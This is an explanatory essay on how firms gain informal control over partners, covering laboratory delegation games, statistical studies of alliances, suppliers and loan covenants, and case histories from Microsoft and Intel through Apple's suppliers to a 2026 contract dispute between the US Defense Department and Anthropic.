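504 people, mostly students at two Zurich universities, took part in the main game and its variants. Participants in the main game played ten rounds, each with a new randomly chosen partner, and earned an average of 33.5 Swiss francs ($35) for about an hour.

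The results fit the model's account of real authority well. Principals who had seen the cards always chose their own favorite, while those who had not followed the agent's recommendation 94% of the time. An agent who was the only one to know the cards therefore usually got his way, even though he had no right to decide.

However, principals gave up the right less often than the model predicts. In two versions of the game, the agent's favorite card paid the principal 35 points, almost as much as her own favorite. She would lose little by handing over the right, and the agent would have more reason to search. A principal who cared only about her expected earnings would therefore hand it over every time, but most did not.

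| Agent's points from the principal's favorite card | Principal's predicted earnings: keeping the right / handing it over | Rounds in which principals handed it over | Principal's actual earnings: keeping / handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 23.3 / 24.0 | 35.5% | 19.1 / 24.9 |
| 20 | 23.3 / 25.6 | 42.7% | 18.4 / 26.6 |

In the version where the agent got 35 points, the predicted gain from handing over the decision right was only 0.7 points, so keeping it looked like a small mistake. The actual gap was much larger. That gap may overstate the benefit of delegating, because principals chose whether to delegate and those who did may have been better players. But Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected the agents to search. Judged by those expectations, 68% of the decisions to keep the right lost the principal money in that version, and 92% did in the other.

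Practice increased delegation a little. When 64 people played a 50-round version with a larger gain from delegating, for average pay of 72 francs, principals still delegated in only 56.5% of the last 25 rounds.

Principals seem to have disliked watching an agent overrule them. Some who had handed over the right to decide found their own favorite card and then saw the agent choose a different one. They were about 20 percentage points less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had seen no cards, although the agent's choice paid both groups the same. Fehr and colleagues also ran a version in which principals who delegated could not search, and so never learned what they had missed. Principals in that version delegated 67% of the time, against 41% in a comparable version where they could search, even though delegating paid better when they could search. Only 28 and 32 people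 played these two versions. Fehr and colleagues think the principals were avoiding regret, and principals who turned down more small gambles in a separate task also delegated less.

People may also value making decisions for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) asked each principal how much effort an agent would have to promise before she would give up control. At that level, she was indifferent between keeping control and delegating. Each option amounted to a gamble with known payoffs, so the experimenters later asked her to price the two gambles with no decision attached to either. If she priced the delegation gamble higher, the difference was what she had been willing to give up to keep control. A large majority of participants valued control in this sense, and on average they priced the delegation gamble about a sixth higher.

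In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) found the same preference in France and Japan. They tested power over others, independence from others and self-reliance as possible motives. Only self-reliance had a significant effect, which suggests that a founder who refuses to share control may want to rely on his own judgment more than to command others. Boards and management teams differ from individual founders. In the laboratory, teams that reach decisions smoothly place much less value on control than individuals do, often none, while teams that quarrel over their decisions value it highly.

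Players who held the right to decide in the Zurich game also searched more than was worthwhile. In the version where the two players' interests differed most, principals who kept the right chose a 66% chance of seeing the cards, although their best response to the effort they expected from the agent was about 55%. Agents without the right chose zero effort between 28% and 50% of the time, depending on the version. A 5% chance of seeing the cards would have cost them 0.06 points and, against a principal with a 50% chance, earned them 0.75 on average.

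Confusion doesn't explain this, because the same agents searched at least as hard as the others when they held the right. Other subordinates searched more than was worthwhile, so average effort was close to the best response.

In the version where each player's preferred card paid the other player 35, the average efforts imply that the principal's preferred card was chosen about 48% of the time when she kept the right to decide. The agent's was chosen about 14% of the time, compared with a predicted 19%, and in the remaining cases neither player was informed. Some partners without formal authority may likewise stop gathering information altogether once they expect others to ignore them. If a supplier's engineers do this, the supplier loses real authority and the developer loses cheap advice.

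Agents' effort can also depend on whether they see the principal's control as legitimate. In *Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Power*, Herz and Zihlmann (2023) used the same card game with two sets of payoffs. When the principal kept the decision right, the agent had the same financial reason to search under both. Under one set, though, delegation would have raised both players' expected earnings. Agents there thought it less legitimate for the principal to keep control, and they searched about 7% less. The agents whose opinions shifted most tended to cut their effort most. The drop is modest, and it was somewhat less clear statistically once Herz and Zihlmann accounted for what agents expected the principal to do. Still, it hurt the principal without any agent having to complain or make a threat.

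### Trust without a court

Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr tested how far reputation can replace a court in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (2004). Seven firms and ten workers traded for 15 rounds. Each firm could hire one worker a round, so at least three workers were unemployed in every round. Each hired worker chose an effort level from 1 to 10. Each unit of effort earned the firm 10 points, while full effort cost the worker 18 points. A selfish worker whom nobody could punish would take the wage and choose an effort of 1.

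The experimenters compared three markets. In one, they enforced whatever effort the contract named. In the other two, nobody enforced effort. In the first of these, every player kept the same identification number throughout, so a firm could go back to a worker it liked. In the second, the numbers changed every round, so a firm could not find a good worker again or avoid a bad one.

When contracts were enforced, firms mostly made offers to the whole market and hired whoever accepted. Most relationships lasted a single round, and firms did not share the gains generously because plenty of workers wanted the job. When contracts were not enforced but participants had fixed ID numbers, firms made private offers to workers who had served them well, split the gains about equally and dropped workers who shirked. Effort was about twice as high as in the anonymous market. It fell in the last round,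 when neither side had future business to protect, as the theory of relational contracts implies.

The firms that could not rely on enforcement got good work by deciding whom to hire again, but they paid higher wages. Workers also gained, because firms had reason to keep reliable partners happy. Players who had started out interchangeable came to depend on each other, although nobody had made an investment specific to the relationship. Mutual dependency between two companies may likewise result from trust, so an investigator who finds it shouldn't assume that one company trapped the other.

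The threat of being dropped was strong in this market because some workers were always unemployed. In *Competition and Relational Contracts* (2008), the same three economists instead created a shortage of workers, which is closer to the market for AI researchers. Firms rewarded good workers with wages above the market average, and workers responded with high effort even though they could shirk and move to another firm at any time. Workers' better outside options made long relationships less common than when jobs were scarce, but firms and workers still cooperated and the market performed about as well.

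These markets were unusually favorable to reputation in one respect, because each firm saw exactly how much effort its worker had made. When a cloud provider delivers chips late, the developer may not know whether the provider favored another customer or had trouble with a factory, and punishing the provider for bad luck could end a good partnership. But companies, unlike the players, can also hear about a partner's conduct from others, which may strengthen reputation outside the laboratory.

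### Control that backfires

A stronger party can also write its demands into the contract, but it may lose some goodwill by doing so. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave an agent 120 points and let him pass any number of them to a principal, who received two for each one he gave up. Before he chose, she could require him to give at least 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. If agents cared only about money, they would give as little as possible, so setting the minimum would always earn the principal more.

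Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. With a minimum of 5, controlled agents gave about half as much on average as agents left free. A minimum of 20 worked better because it forced agents who would otherwise have given little to give more, which offset much of the lost goodwill. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their choice. Many principals seem to have foreseen this, since most of those who could set a minimum of 5 or 10 chose not to.

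Incentives can do similar damage. Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2024), in *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation*, ran eight experiments in which one player offers pay and another decides how much effort to give in return. Incentive contracts reduced voluntary cooperation even after the experimenters abolished them. This also happened in repeated relationships, although repetition itself strongly raised effort. A lender that ties its funding to revenue targets and later drops them may therefore not get back the cooperation it had before.

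The evidence that control backfires is weaker than the original result suggests. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants. Some agents again gave less under control, but usually not by enough to cancel the gain from the minimum. In a setting with informal agreements, the negative effect of imposing a minimum also disappeared when it applied to both parties, which suggests that a company could avoid some resentment by accepting the limits it asks of its partner.

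Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee, so no choice cost anyone money. The harm from control then clearly outweighed the benefit. People seem readier to punish distrust when it costs them nothing, but a company that cuts back its cooperation in protest usually loses money.

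## Statistical studies of alliances, suppliers and lenders

Studies of real companies avoid the small stakes of the laboratory but lose its main advantage, because firms choose their partners instead of being assigned them. If small drug developers with excellent science both raise more money and get better terms from large partners, a comparison of contracts will show that richer developers keep more control, even if the partners care only about the science. The data will also leave out developers that turned down every offer. Studies of alliances, suppliers and lenders differ mostly in how well they deal with this problem, known as selection.

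### Alliance contracts

Biotechnology has long resembled today's AI industry in that small research firms with uncertain products depend on much larger companies for money, factories and customers. In 1994 Aghion and Tirole analyzed such partnerships using the property-rights rule that control should go to the party whose investment matters most. They added that a research firm short of cash may not get control even when it should.

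Suppose a drug will be worth 100 if a research firm controls its development and 80 if a pharmaceutical company does. If the research firm has control, it gets 60 and the company gets 40. If the company has control, the research firm gets 20 and the company gets 60. Control is therefore worth 40 to the research firm and 20 to the company, so the research firm should be able to buy it for, say, 30. If the research firm has no cash, the company keeps control and the drug is worth 20 less. Promising the company a larger share of later profits would not fully solve the problem, because it would weaken the research firm's incentive to work hard.

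In *The Control of Technology Alliances*, Lerner and Merges (1998) studied about 200 biotechnology alliances. They counted how many of 25 possible rights each contract gave the financing firm, such as the right to manufacture the product, to market it alone or to shelve the project. Most of these rights carry no vote in the smaller research firm. Research firms with more revenue, bigger research budgets and more cash gave away fewer of these rights. Lerner and Merges concluded that the research firm's finances shaped the division of control more than any shared interest in maximizing the project's value.

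They also expected research firms to keep more control over early-stage projects, because the work is hard to specify in a contract. In the simple correlations, research firms kept less control over these projects, though firms with early-stage projects may also have been poorer.

The rights did not always come as a package; if they had, a count of them would mean little. Only ten of the 300 possible pairs were made up of rights that each appeared in at least two-thirds of the contracts containing the other, and dropping four rights to break up those pairs hardly changed the results. Lerner and Merges also controlled for the year of signing, in case research firms happened to be richer in years when contracts differed for other reasons. These checks do not rule out that better science brings both money and good terms.

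Their three case studies show how the bargaining went. In January 1978 ALZA, which developed new ways of delivering drugs, had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it took in. The Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy rescued it in return for eight of the eleven board seats, 80% of the votes and the power to block ALZA's other alliances. This gave Ciba-Geigy nearly complete formal authority over ALZA, but it had much less real authority over the research. ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions. In November 1981 Ciba-Geigy gave up and agreed to sell its shares back.

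ImmuLogic, an allergy drug developer, feared in 1991 that a large partner would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic ran out of money. It sold shares to the public in May and signed with Marion Merrell Dow in December, keeping rights that included an equal say in planning American marketing. As in Rubinstein's bargaining model, being able to wait brought better terms. The case also illustrates the selection problem, because investors presumably bought the shares for the same scientific promise that attracted Marion Merrell Dow.

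In the third case, Repligen and Eli Lilly divided control in 1992 largely according to skill. Lilly made all the marketing decisions, while Repligen kept manufacturing and much of the control over its lead drug. In the negotiations that left it in charge of manufacturing, Repligen accepted a lower royalty, but Lilly agreed to buy the drug at a price above Repligen's expected manufacturing cost. Counting control rights does not capture such trades between control and money.

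The state of the stock market is a better test than a firm's own bank balance because no single biotechnology firm can cause a boom or a slump. In *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003) used this test on 200 agreements and found that small firms seemed to rely more on alliances to fund their research when public share offerings became scarce. In an earlier version covering 1980 to 1995, Lerner and Tsai (2000) reported that agreements signed in lean periods that gave most of the control to the large partner were significantly less successful than other alliances. The two sides were also unusually likely to renegotiate these agreements if the market recovered.

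This fits the argument about cash, but a slump can also change which firms sign. If the firms that gave up the most control in bad years had the weakest drugs, their alliances would have done badly under any contract. Weak drugs explain the renegotiations less convincingly, since few firms would bother to revise a contract for a hopeless product. But renegotiation doesn't prove that the first contract was wasteful, because a small firm that can suddenly raise money elsewhere can ask for more even if it wasn't.

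### Trust and written contracts

Firms that have worked together may need fewer formal protections. Gulati (1995), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust*, examined alliances made between 1970 and 1989 in several industries. Companies that had allied with each other before were less likely to include a shareholding in the next alliance. Gulati argued that repeated dealings create trust, which partly replaces shared ownership. Economists who treated each deal as if the partners had just met therefore overlooked the effect of earlier dealings.

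Partners that fall out rarely sign a second agreement, so repeat alliances mostly join firms that got on well the first time. The first alliance may have created the trust, or it may only have revealed which firms were trustworthy. The second deal may also have been smaller or simpler, with no need for a shareholding. Gulati and Sytch (2008), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, studied the suppliers of two American car makers and found that trust did not build steadily with time and that relationships went through an early period of ambivalence. A few years of cooperation are therefore weak evidence that two companies trust each other.

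Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, questioned the common view that trust replaces contracts. They surveyed managers about information services their companies bought from outside. Managers who used more customized contracts also reported more "relational governance", meaning trust, information sharing and other habits of cooperation. Having both was associated with better results. But a manager who values a supplier may well invest in both, so one might not have caused the other.

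Other researchers have found evidence both that informal control replaces formal contract terms and that the two go together. In a 2004 study of offshore oil drilling, Kenneth Corts and Jasjit Singh found that oil companies used fixed prices less often with drillers they hired frequently. A fixed price per well gives the driller a reason to hurry, while a daily rate rewards a slow driller. Presumably the prospect of more work was enough to keep the frequently hired drillers from working slowly. Michael Ryall and Rachelle Sampson, in a 2009 study of technology development agreements, found that firms with a history of deals wrote more detailed contracts and were more likely to include penalties. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 149 studies, Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau found that contracts, trust and norms of cooperation together improved relationships and reduced opportunism.

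These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because contract clauses serve different purposes. A fixed price protects the oil company against a slow driller, but the driller's hope of future business can protect it just as well. A clause that specifies who tests a component, or who tells whom about a delay, helps two firms coordinate, and firms learn with experience which clauses they need. The surveys also give little sign that detailed contracts regularly destroy goodwill, as the minimum payments did for many players in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. But companies expect to sign contracts, whereas a student may take a minimum payment as an insult.

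### Dependence between firms

Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, applied Emerson's distinction between how unequal a relationship is and how much both sides need it to mergers. Research on companies had made little use of the distinction until then. In principle, a firm that depends heavily on another could solve the problem by merging with it, but the stronger firm profits from that dependence and has little reason to agree. If both firms need each other badly, both gain from merging.

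Among American public companies from 1985 to 2000, mutual dependence made mergers across industries more likely, and an imbalance of power made them less likely. Informal control may therefore last longest in unequal relationships, where the weaker side most wants to escape and the stronger side prefers to keep things as they are.

Ahern and Harford (2014) treated the economy as a network of industries and also found more mergers between industries with stronger customer-supplier ties, after controlling for valuation, size and economic conditions. But trade between two industries is only a rough measure of how much one firm needs another. Later researchers using more precise methods found much weaker support for Pfeffer's early finding that this trade explained the pattern of mergers between industries.

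Gulati and Sytch (2007) took more direct measurements by surveying buyers at Ford and Chrysler. After 37 interviews, they asked the employees responsible for 120 car components about the two largest suppliers of each one. A little over half of the buyers replied, giving usable data on 151 relationships with 113 suppliers. Questions about dependence covered the share of the supplier's sales that went to the car maker, how hard it would be to switch and whether other suppliers were available. For performance, buyers compared the supplier with the best alternative on measures such as price, quality and defects. Managers at the two companies checked some of the answers against internal records, and the correlations were above 0.9.

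Car makers did somewhat worse when the supplier needed them more than they needed the supplier, although Gulati and Sytch had expected them to do better. A one-standard-deviation increase in this advantage went with a performance rating about 0.15 points lower on a seven-point scale, but the estimate became statistically insignificant after accounting for how well the two firms shared information. An advantage for the supplier made no clear difference. A one-standard-deviation increase in mutual dependence went with a rating about half a point higher, partly because firms that needed each other solved more problems together and exchanged more accurate and timely information. Trust did not explain this result, since car makers in highly dependent relationships were not significantly more trusting.

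*Creating Value Together*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that a dominant partner can end up with "a bigger share of a rapidly shrinking pie". Piskorski and Casciaro reached a similar conclusion from the profit rates of American industries between 1977 and 1992. They argued that when mutual dependence is high, resentment about unfair terms reduces trade so much that the stronger side can earn less than it would in an equal relationship.

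The study of car makers measured only the buyers' satisfaction, and a weak supplier probably sees things differently. *The effect of Keiretsu affiliation and resource dependencies on supplier firm performance* (2006) covers all 470 first-tier parts suppliers in Japan and measures the suppliers' own performance. Suppliers did better when they depended less on the car maker and the car maker depended more on them. A supplier can therefore benefit from power even if a car maker does not, and a partnership that satisfies the dominant company may still be bad for the weaker one.

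Cause and effect are difficult to separate in the American study because buyers give more business to suppliers that perform well. Gulati and Sytch therefore estimated the effects of mutual dependence and supplier performance on each other together, and found that good performance did increase mutual dependence. To isolate the effect of dependence on performance, they used the complexity of the component, assuming that it affected the supplier's performance only by binding the two firms together.

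That assumption is questionable because few firms can make a complex part well, so the chosen supplier may outperform the next-best one for that reason alone. The questions also overlap somewhat. Buyers rated a supplier's performance against the best alternative, but the scarcity of good alternatives was part of the measure of dependence. A supplier much better than its rivals would score highly on both measures even if dependence did not improve cooperation.

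A change that a firm did not choose gives a cleaner test. When two advertising agencies merge, a client of both has one supplier where it used to have two. *Resource Dependence Dynamics* uses such mergers to test the prediction that shared clients would withdraw business, depending on their alternatives and their history with the agencies. The clients did react to the mergers. Agencies may still have chosen merger partners with the clients in mind, but the clients did not choose to become more dependent.

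*Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) examines start-ups that can foresee the risk of taking money from a large company in their own line of business. Such an investor may give the start-up access to a factory or a sales force, but it may also copy the start-up's technology. A venture capital fund offers less help with manufacturing but mostly wants the start-up to succeed. The study follows the funding rounds of 701 American technology start-ups in five industries from 1979 to 2003 and records when a corporation invested.

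Start-ups accepted corporate investors more often when they needed money or manufacturing capacity that big companies were especially able to supply. They also did so more often when they could protect themselves, either through trade secrets or by waiting until a later funding round, when the product is further along and other investors are usually there to resist pressure. One venture capitalist warned that a start-up that takes corporate money too early "becomes a development arm for the corporation."

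Interviews for the study suggest why some investors choose not to have formal authority. Directors owe a duty to the company whose board they sit on, and many corporate investors told Katila and colleagues that they preferred not to have a seat so that they could pursue their own company's interests more freely. One said that its investments had given it leverage in contract negotiations and input into the start-ups' product development. The lack of a board seat is therefore poor evidence that an investor means to stay out of a company's decisions.

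The sample contains only start-ups that had already attracted professional investors, so it leaves out those with the weakest bargaining positions. The data are better evidence of what founders feared than of what corporate investors later did. If start-ups that expect to lose their technology avoid corporate investors, the partnerships that form will look safer than corporate investment would be for start-ups in general.

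### Lenders after a broken covenant

Loans provide the best measurements of influence without votes, because researchers can date the jump in the lender's bargaining power. A loan covenant is a condition that the borrower has to keep meeting, such as holding its debt below a set multiple of its earnings. Breaking one counts as a default even if the borrower has never missed a payment. The lender can then demand the whole loan back or cancel any unused credit. Lenders almost always waive the breach, but they usually want something in return.

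Digital Generation Systems broke a limit on its debt in September 2005. To get a waiver, it accepted a cut in its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, an interest rate one percentage point higher, tighter limits on dividends and a 50% cut in how much it could invest. It was not close to bankruptcy, and its cash flow was very strong the following year.

Lenders can also influence decisions that the loan agreement does not cover. American law discourages them from managing a borrower directly, so they tend to make suggestions when the borrower asks for a waiver. After the doughnut company Krispy Kreme broke a covenant, its concessions included replacing its chief executive with a turnaround specialist. As with a consent right, the lender gets something in return for not using a formal right.

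In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) found that between 10% and 20% of American nonfinancial public companies reported a covenant breach in their filings in any given year from 1996 to 2008. In a 2009 working-paper version, Nini and colleagues describe a program that searched the filings for "covenant" close to terms such as "not in compliance". It caught about 90% of actual breaches in a sample checked by hand. They concentrated on 4,412 new breaches, those by firms with none in the previous four quarters.

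In the year before breaching a loan covenant, companies forced out their chief executives at a steady rate of about 1.5% per quarter. The rate rose to about 3% in the quarter of the breach and nearly 4% in the next one. The companies' total assets had been growing by 10% a year but shrank by 6% in the year after the breach, and the companies also made fewer acquisitions and invested less. To separate the effect of the breach from that of the bad results that led to it, Nini and colleagues compared these companies with others in similar condition, controlling for the financial ratios that covenants usually limit.

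| After a new breach | Simple comparison | Compared with firms in similar condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive forced out within a year | 6.6 percentage points more likely | Just under 4 points more likely |
| Firm drops out of the data in financial distress within a year | About 4 points more likely | 1 to 1.5 points more likely |
| Operating cash flow a year later, as a share of assets | Median rises from about 3% to 6% | 2.7 points higher |

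Dismissals rose about twice as much as they did after a very large fall (two standard deviations) in operating cash flow. The data on chief executives cover only the 1,500 companies in a Standard & Poor's index, so this result may not hold for smaller firms.

Companies that break covenants are already in decline, so the decline itself could explain the dismissals. The timing makes this less likely, because performance had been worsening for at least a year before the breach, yet dismissals rose only when it happened. The pattern was much the same among the companies in breach that the stock market valued more highly.

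A harder objection is that a breach also alarms the board, which may dismiss the chief executive without prompting from the bank. Managers can also sometimes avoid a breach by adjusting the accounts or renegotiating early, so the breaches that appear in filings may come from the firms least able to avoid them.

Other research suggests that lenders themselves cause the changes that follow covenant breaches. Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts (2008) compared firms just above and just below their covenant limits. These firms are in almost the same condition, but lenders can call in the loans only of those that have crossed the limit. Investment fell sharply at those firms. Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2018), in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence*, found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24% after breaches, and most of the new directors had links to creditors.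 An alarmed board could have recruited outsiders from anywhere, so lenders seem to have used their leverage, without a vote, to get people they knew into positions of formal authority.

*Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* uses U.S. Census Bureau data on individual workplaces to show that companies that breached their loan terms cut jobs and investment and closed workplaces mainly in side businesses and less productive units. The changes were concentrated in companies where conflicts between managers and shareholders were worst and where the main lenders had experience in the industry. The link to lenders' experience suggests that lenders influenced the changes, and that managers were not just saving money out of fear after a breach.

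This influence may hurt shareholders, because lenders get no share of extra profits and so may push a borrower to give up risky projects that would have paid off. It can also help shareholders by stopping managers from expanding for their own sake. The evidence suggests that it helps them at the average firm. Shares fell in the month a company reported a breach, then beat comparable shares by about 0.45% a month over the following two years. Several earlier studies looked only at the days around the announcement and concluded that the breach did harm. The average includes some firms whose lenders cut too much.

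*Debt Contracting on Management* examines loan agreements that restrict changes of management. A lender may want this restriction because a new chief executive can take the company in a riskier direction. The lender can then help keep a chief executive in the job, and a count of dismissals after loan breaches would miss that influence.

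## Case histories of supplier and customer pressure

Loan data show that borrowers change their behavior after a lender gains bargaining power, but the data seldom show what the lender asked for or what other options the borrower had. Court findings, bankruptcy papers and company announcements sometimes include these details.

### Microsoft and Intel, 1995

In the mid-1990s most personal computers combined an Intel processor with Microsoft's Windows, so the two companies needed each other. But Intel's smaller rival AMD also made processors that ran Windows, while Intel could not have sold nearly as many chips for use with any other operating system.

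By early 1995 Intel had almost finished Native Signal Processing (NSP), software that let its processors do sound and video work that usually needed a separate chip. Intel vice president Steven McGeady testified that NSP offered "substantially improved video and graphics performance", and the U.S. Department of Justice relied on that testimony in its antitrust case against Microsoft. Programmers could write for NSP directly without going through Windows, and Intel was preparing versions for other operating systems, so programs that used NSP would be easier to move off Windows. Microsoft did not want Windows to become a "commodity". Senior Microsoft executive Paul Maritz explained at the trial that software is worth less when many competitors sell roughly the same thing.

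Microsoft also had a technical complaint, because Intel had written NSP for Windows 3.1 just as Microsoft was about to release Windows 95. That was a fair reason to ask for a new version, but according to IT Pro Today's *Findings of fact in the Microsoft antitrust case*, Bill Gates admitted asking Andy Grove, Intel's chief executive, to "not ship" the software.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact*, issued by Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson in November 1999, describes the threat. Gates told Grove that Intel could not count on Microsoft to support its next generation of processors as long as it spent its chip profits on free software that competed with Windows. Intel's executives knew that they would struggle to sell those processors if Microsoft stopped helping to make them work with Windows and told computer makers so. By the end of July 1995 Intel had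 agreed to stop promoting NSP. Microsoft later built parts of it into Windows, but Jackson found that at the end of 1998 Windows still lacked important features that Intel had been ready to offer three years earlier.

Computer makers had also noticed Microsoft's attitude. That October, Gates wrote to colleagues that Intel thought Microsoft had all the computer makers on hold with its "NSP chill". Grove told Fortune the following year that Intel had "caved".

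Microsoft (1999) replied that Jackson's findings ignored competition and innovation in the software industry. In 2001 an appeals court reversed part of Jackson's later judgment but upheld Microsoft's liability for a similar threat. Microsoft had told Intel that it would support a competing AMD technology unless Intel stopped helping Sun Microsystems with Java, another way of writing programs that could run without Windows. Microsoft would have lost little by supporting AMD, so the threat was easy to believe.

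Intel could have released NSP anyway, but it needed computer makers to install the software, and they depended on Microsoft even more than Intel did. Intel could also have complained to the Justice Department, which was already watching Microsoft, but the trial did not begin until October 1998, and Intel needed to sell processors in 1995.

### Google, Acer and Alibaba, 2012

Acer, a Taiwanese company, was the world's fourth-largest supplier of personal computers, Perez reported in the South China Morning Post, and also sold phones that ran Google's Android. At a Shanghai event on September 13, 2012, it was due to launch a phone that ran Aliyun, an operating system developed by the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Reporters arrived to find the event canceled. An Alibaba official told them the reason was "internal", according to Tom's Hardware's *Acer Nukes Smartphone Launch Due to Google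 Threat*.

Alibaba then issued a statement blaming Google. It said Google had notified Acer that it would end their cooperation on Android and the related technology licenses if the phone ran Aliyun. Acer also attributed the cancellation to "pressure" from Google, and a Google spokeswoman in China had "nothing to share", according to China Daily's *Acer cancels launch amid 'pressure'* (2012). Neither company published the notice, so its exact terms are known only from Alibaba's account.

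Google did not dispute that it had intervened, but it defended its position. Acer belonged to the Open Handset Alliance, a group of companies that had promised not to sell phones with incompatible versions of Android. Google considered the launch a breach of that promise, according to BIIA, a business information association. Alibaba replied that Aliyun was built on the open-source system Linux and was not a version of Android. Andy Rubin, who ran Android at Google, agreed that Aliyun was "not part of the Android ecosystem", according to The Fonecast's *Did Google influence cause Acer Aliyun smartphone launch to be cancelled?* (2012). But he pointed out that it used Android's software tools and that its app store carried Android apps, some of them pirated. He argued that a company that borrowed so much from Android could not expect help from Android's partners.

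Google could therefore cite a promise, but it enforced that promise by threatening to stop cooperating, not by suing. Android's basic code is free, so Acer could have kept making Android phones without Google, but it would have lost Google's app store and technical help. These mattered most outside China, where buyers expected Google's services. Giving up one Chinese model was a much smaller loss for Acer. Google could easily do without a minor phone maker, and letting Acer go ahead might have encouraged larger companies to do the same.

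Other manufacturers already sold Aliyun phones, and Alibaba said its strategy would not change. In 2015 it paid $590 million for a stake in Meizu, a smaller Chinese phone maker that sold phones running the system. Acer might have been able to launch the phone through a separate company or ask Google for an exemption, but nobody has published evidence that it tried.

### Apple and two of its suppliers

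Google and Microsoft had leverage as suppliers, while Apple had it as a customer.

Imagination Technologies, a British company, designed the graphics processors in the iPhone. In the year to April 2016, Apple paid it £60.7 million in license fees and royalties, about half of Imagination's revenue. Apple also owned about 8% of the company's shares. In March 2016, Apple confirmed that it had discussed buying Imagination but said it did not plan to make an offer.

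On April 3, 2017, Imagination told the London Stock Exchange that Apple intended to stop using its designs in new products within 15 months to two years. Imagination's shares lost about 60% of their value that day. The company also said that Apple had shown no evidence that it could design its own graphics processor without infringing Imagination's patents, and that the two companies were discussing alternative terms. Apple later gave a different account, saying it had stopped accepting new designs in late 2015 and had given Imagination as much notice as possible. In either account, Apple needed no votes and very little bargaining. Over several years it had developed an alternative and hired some of Imagination's engineers.

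Imagination put itself up for sale that June, and the investment firm Canyon Bridge agreed to buy it for £550 million in September. Imagination had bought a processor business, MIPS, in 2013, partly to widen its range, but MIPS did not make up for the loss of Apple. Its patents protected it better. In January 2020 Imagination announced a new license agreement with Apple, which apparently still had some use for its technology.

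GT Advanced Technologies, an American maker of industrial furnaces, bound itself to Apple much more tightly. In October 2013, GT agreed to produce sapphire, a very hard material for phone screens, at an Apple-owned plant in Mesa, Arizona. Apple would advance $578 million for the furnaces in four installments, and GT would repay it over five years. GT accepted limits on selling sapphire to Apple's competitors, but Apple did not promise to buy any of GT's sapphire.

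GT's chief operating officer, Daniel Squiller, said in an affidavit for the bankruptcy court that Apple had first planned to buy the furnaces from GT, then insisted that GT borrow the money and own them itself. By then, he said, GT had lost the chance to work with Apple's rivals because it had spent months focused exclusively on Apple. Apple's negotiators told GT that other suppliers accepted similar terms and that it should put on its "big boy pants" and agree.

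The plant struggled to make sapphire of the required size and quality. Apple paid $439 million but withheld the last installment of $139 million. The new iPhones came out in September 2014 without sapphire screens, and GT filed for bankruptcy on October 6.

Squiller was asking a court to release GT from the contract, so he had reason to make Apple look harsh. Apple's lawyers objected that GT was trying to portray their client as a "coercive bully". In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that GT had missed its performance targets and misled investors about the consequences. Manufacturing failures therefore seem to explain the bankruptcy at least as much as bargaining power does. The contract determined who would bear most of the cost of those failures, and GT had accepted it before building anything.

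GT was in a similar position to Benjamin Klein's printer, who buys a press to serve a single publisher, except that Apple applied much of the pressure before GT invested. GT's best chance to refuse was in 2013, when it was still selling furnaces to other companies. It could have asked for a minimum order, or for the original arrangement, in which Apple would have owned the furnaces. Once GT had filled the plant with more than 2,000 furnaces, refusing Apple would have left it with a huge debt and few other buyers. Apple also lost money and a planned feature, but it could still sell iPhones with ordinary glass.

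### The US Defense Department and Anthropic, 2026

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms always prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (N.D. Cal. 2026). The limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the Defense Department asked Claude and could not change or switch off a model the department had installed. The department granted Anthropic a security clearance with these limits in place and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

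That fall the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract.

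Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a legal category for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems, and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

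The two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. Lin later counted this inconsistency against the government. The second threat also showed Anthropic how much the department wanted Claude.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had already offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

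Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

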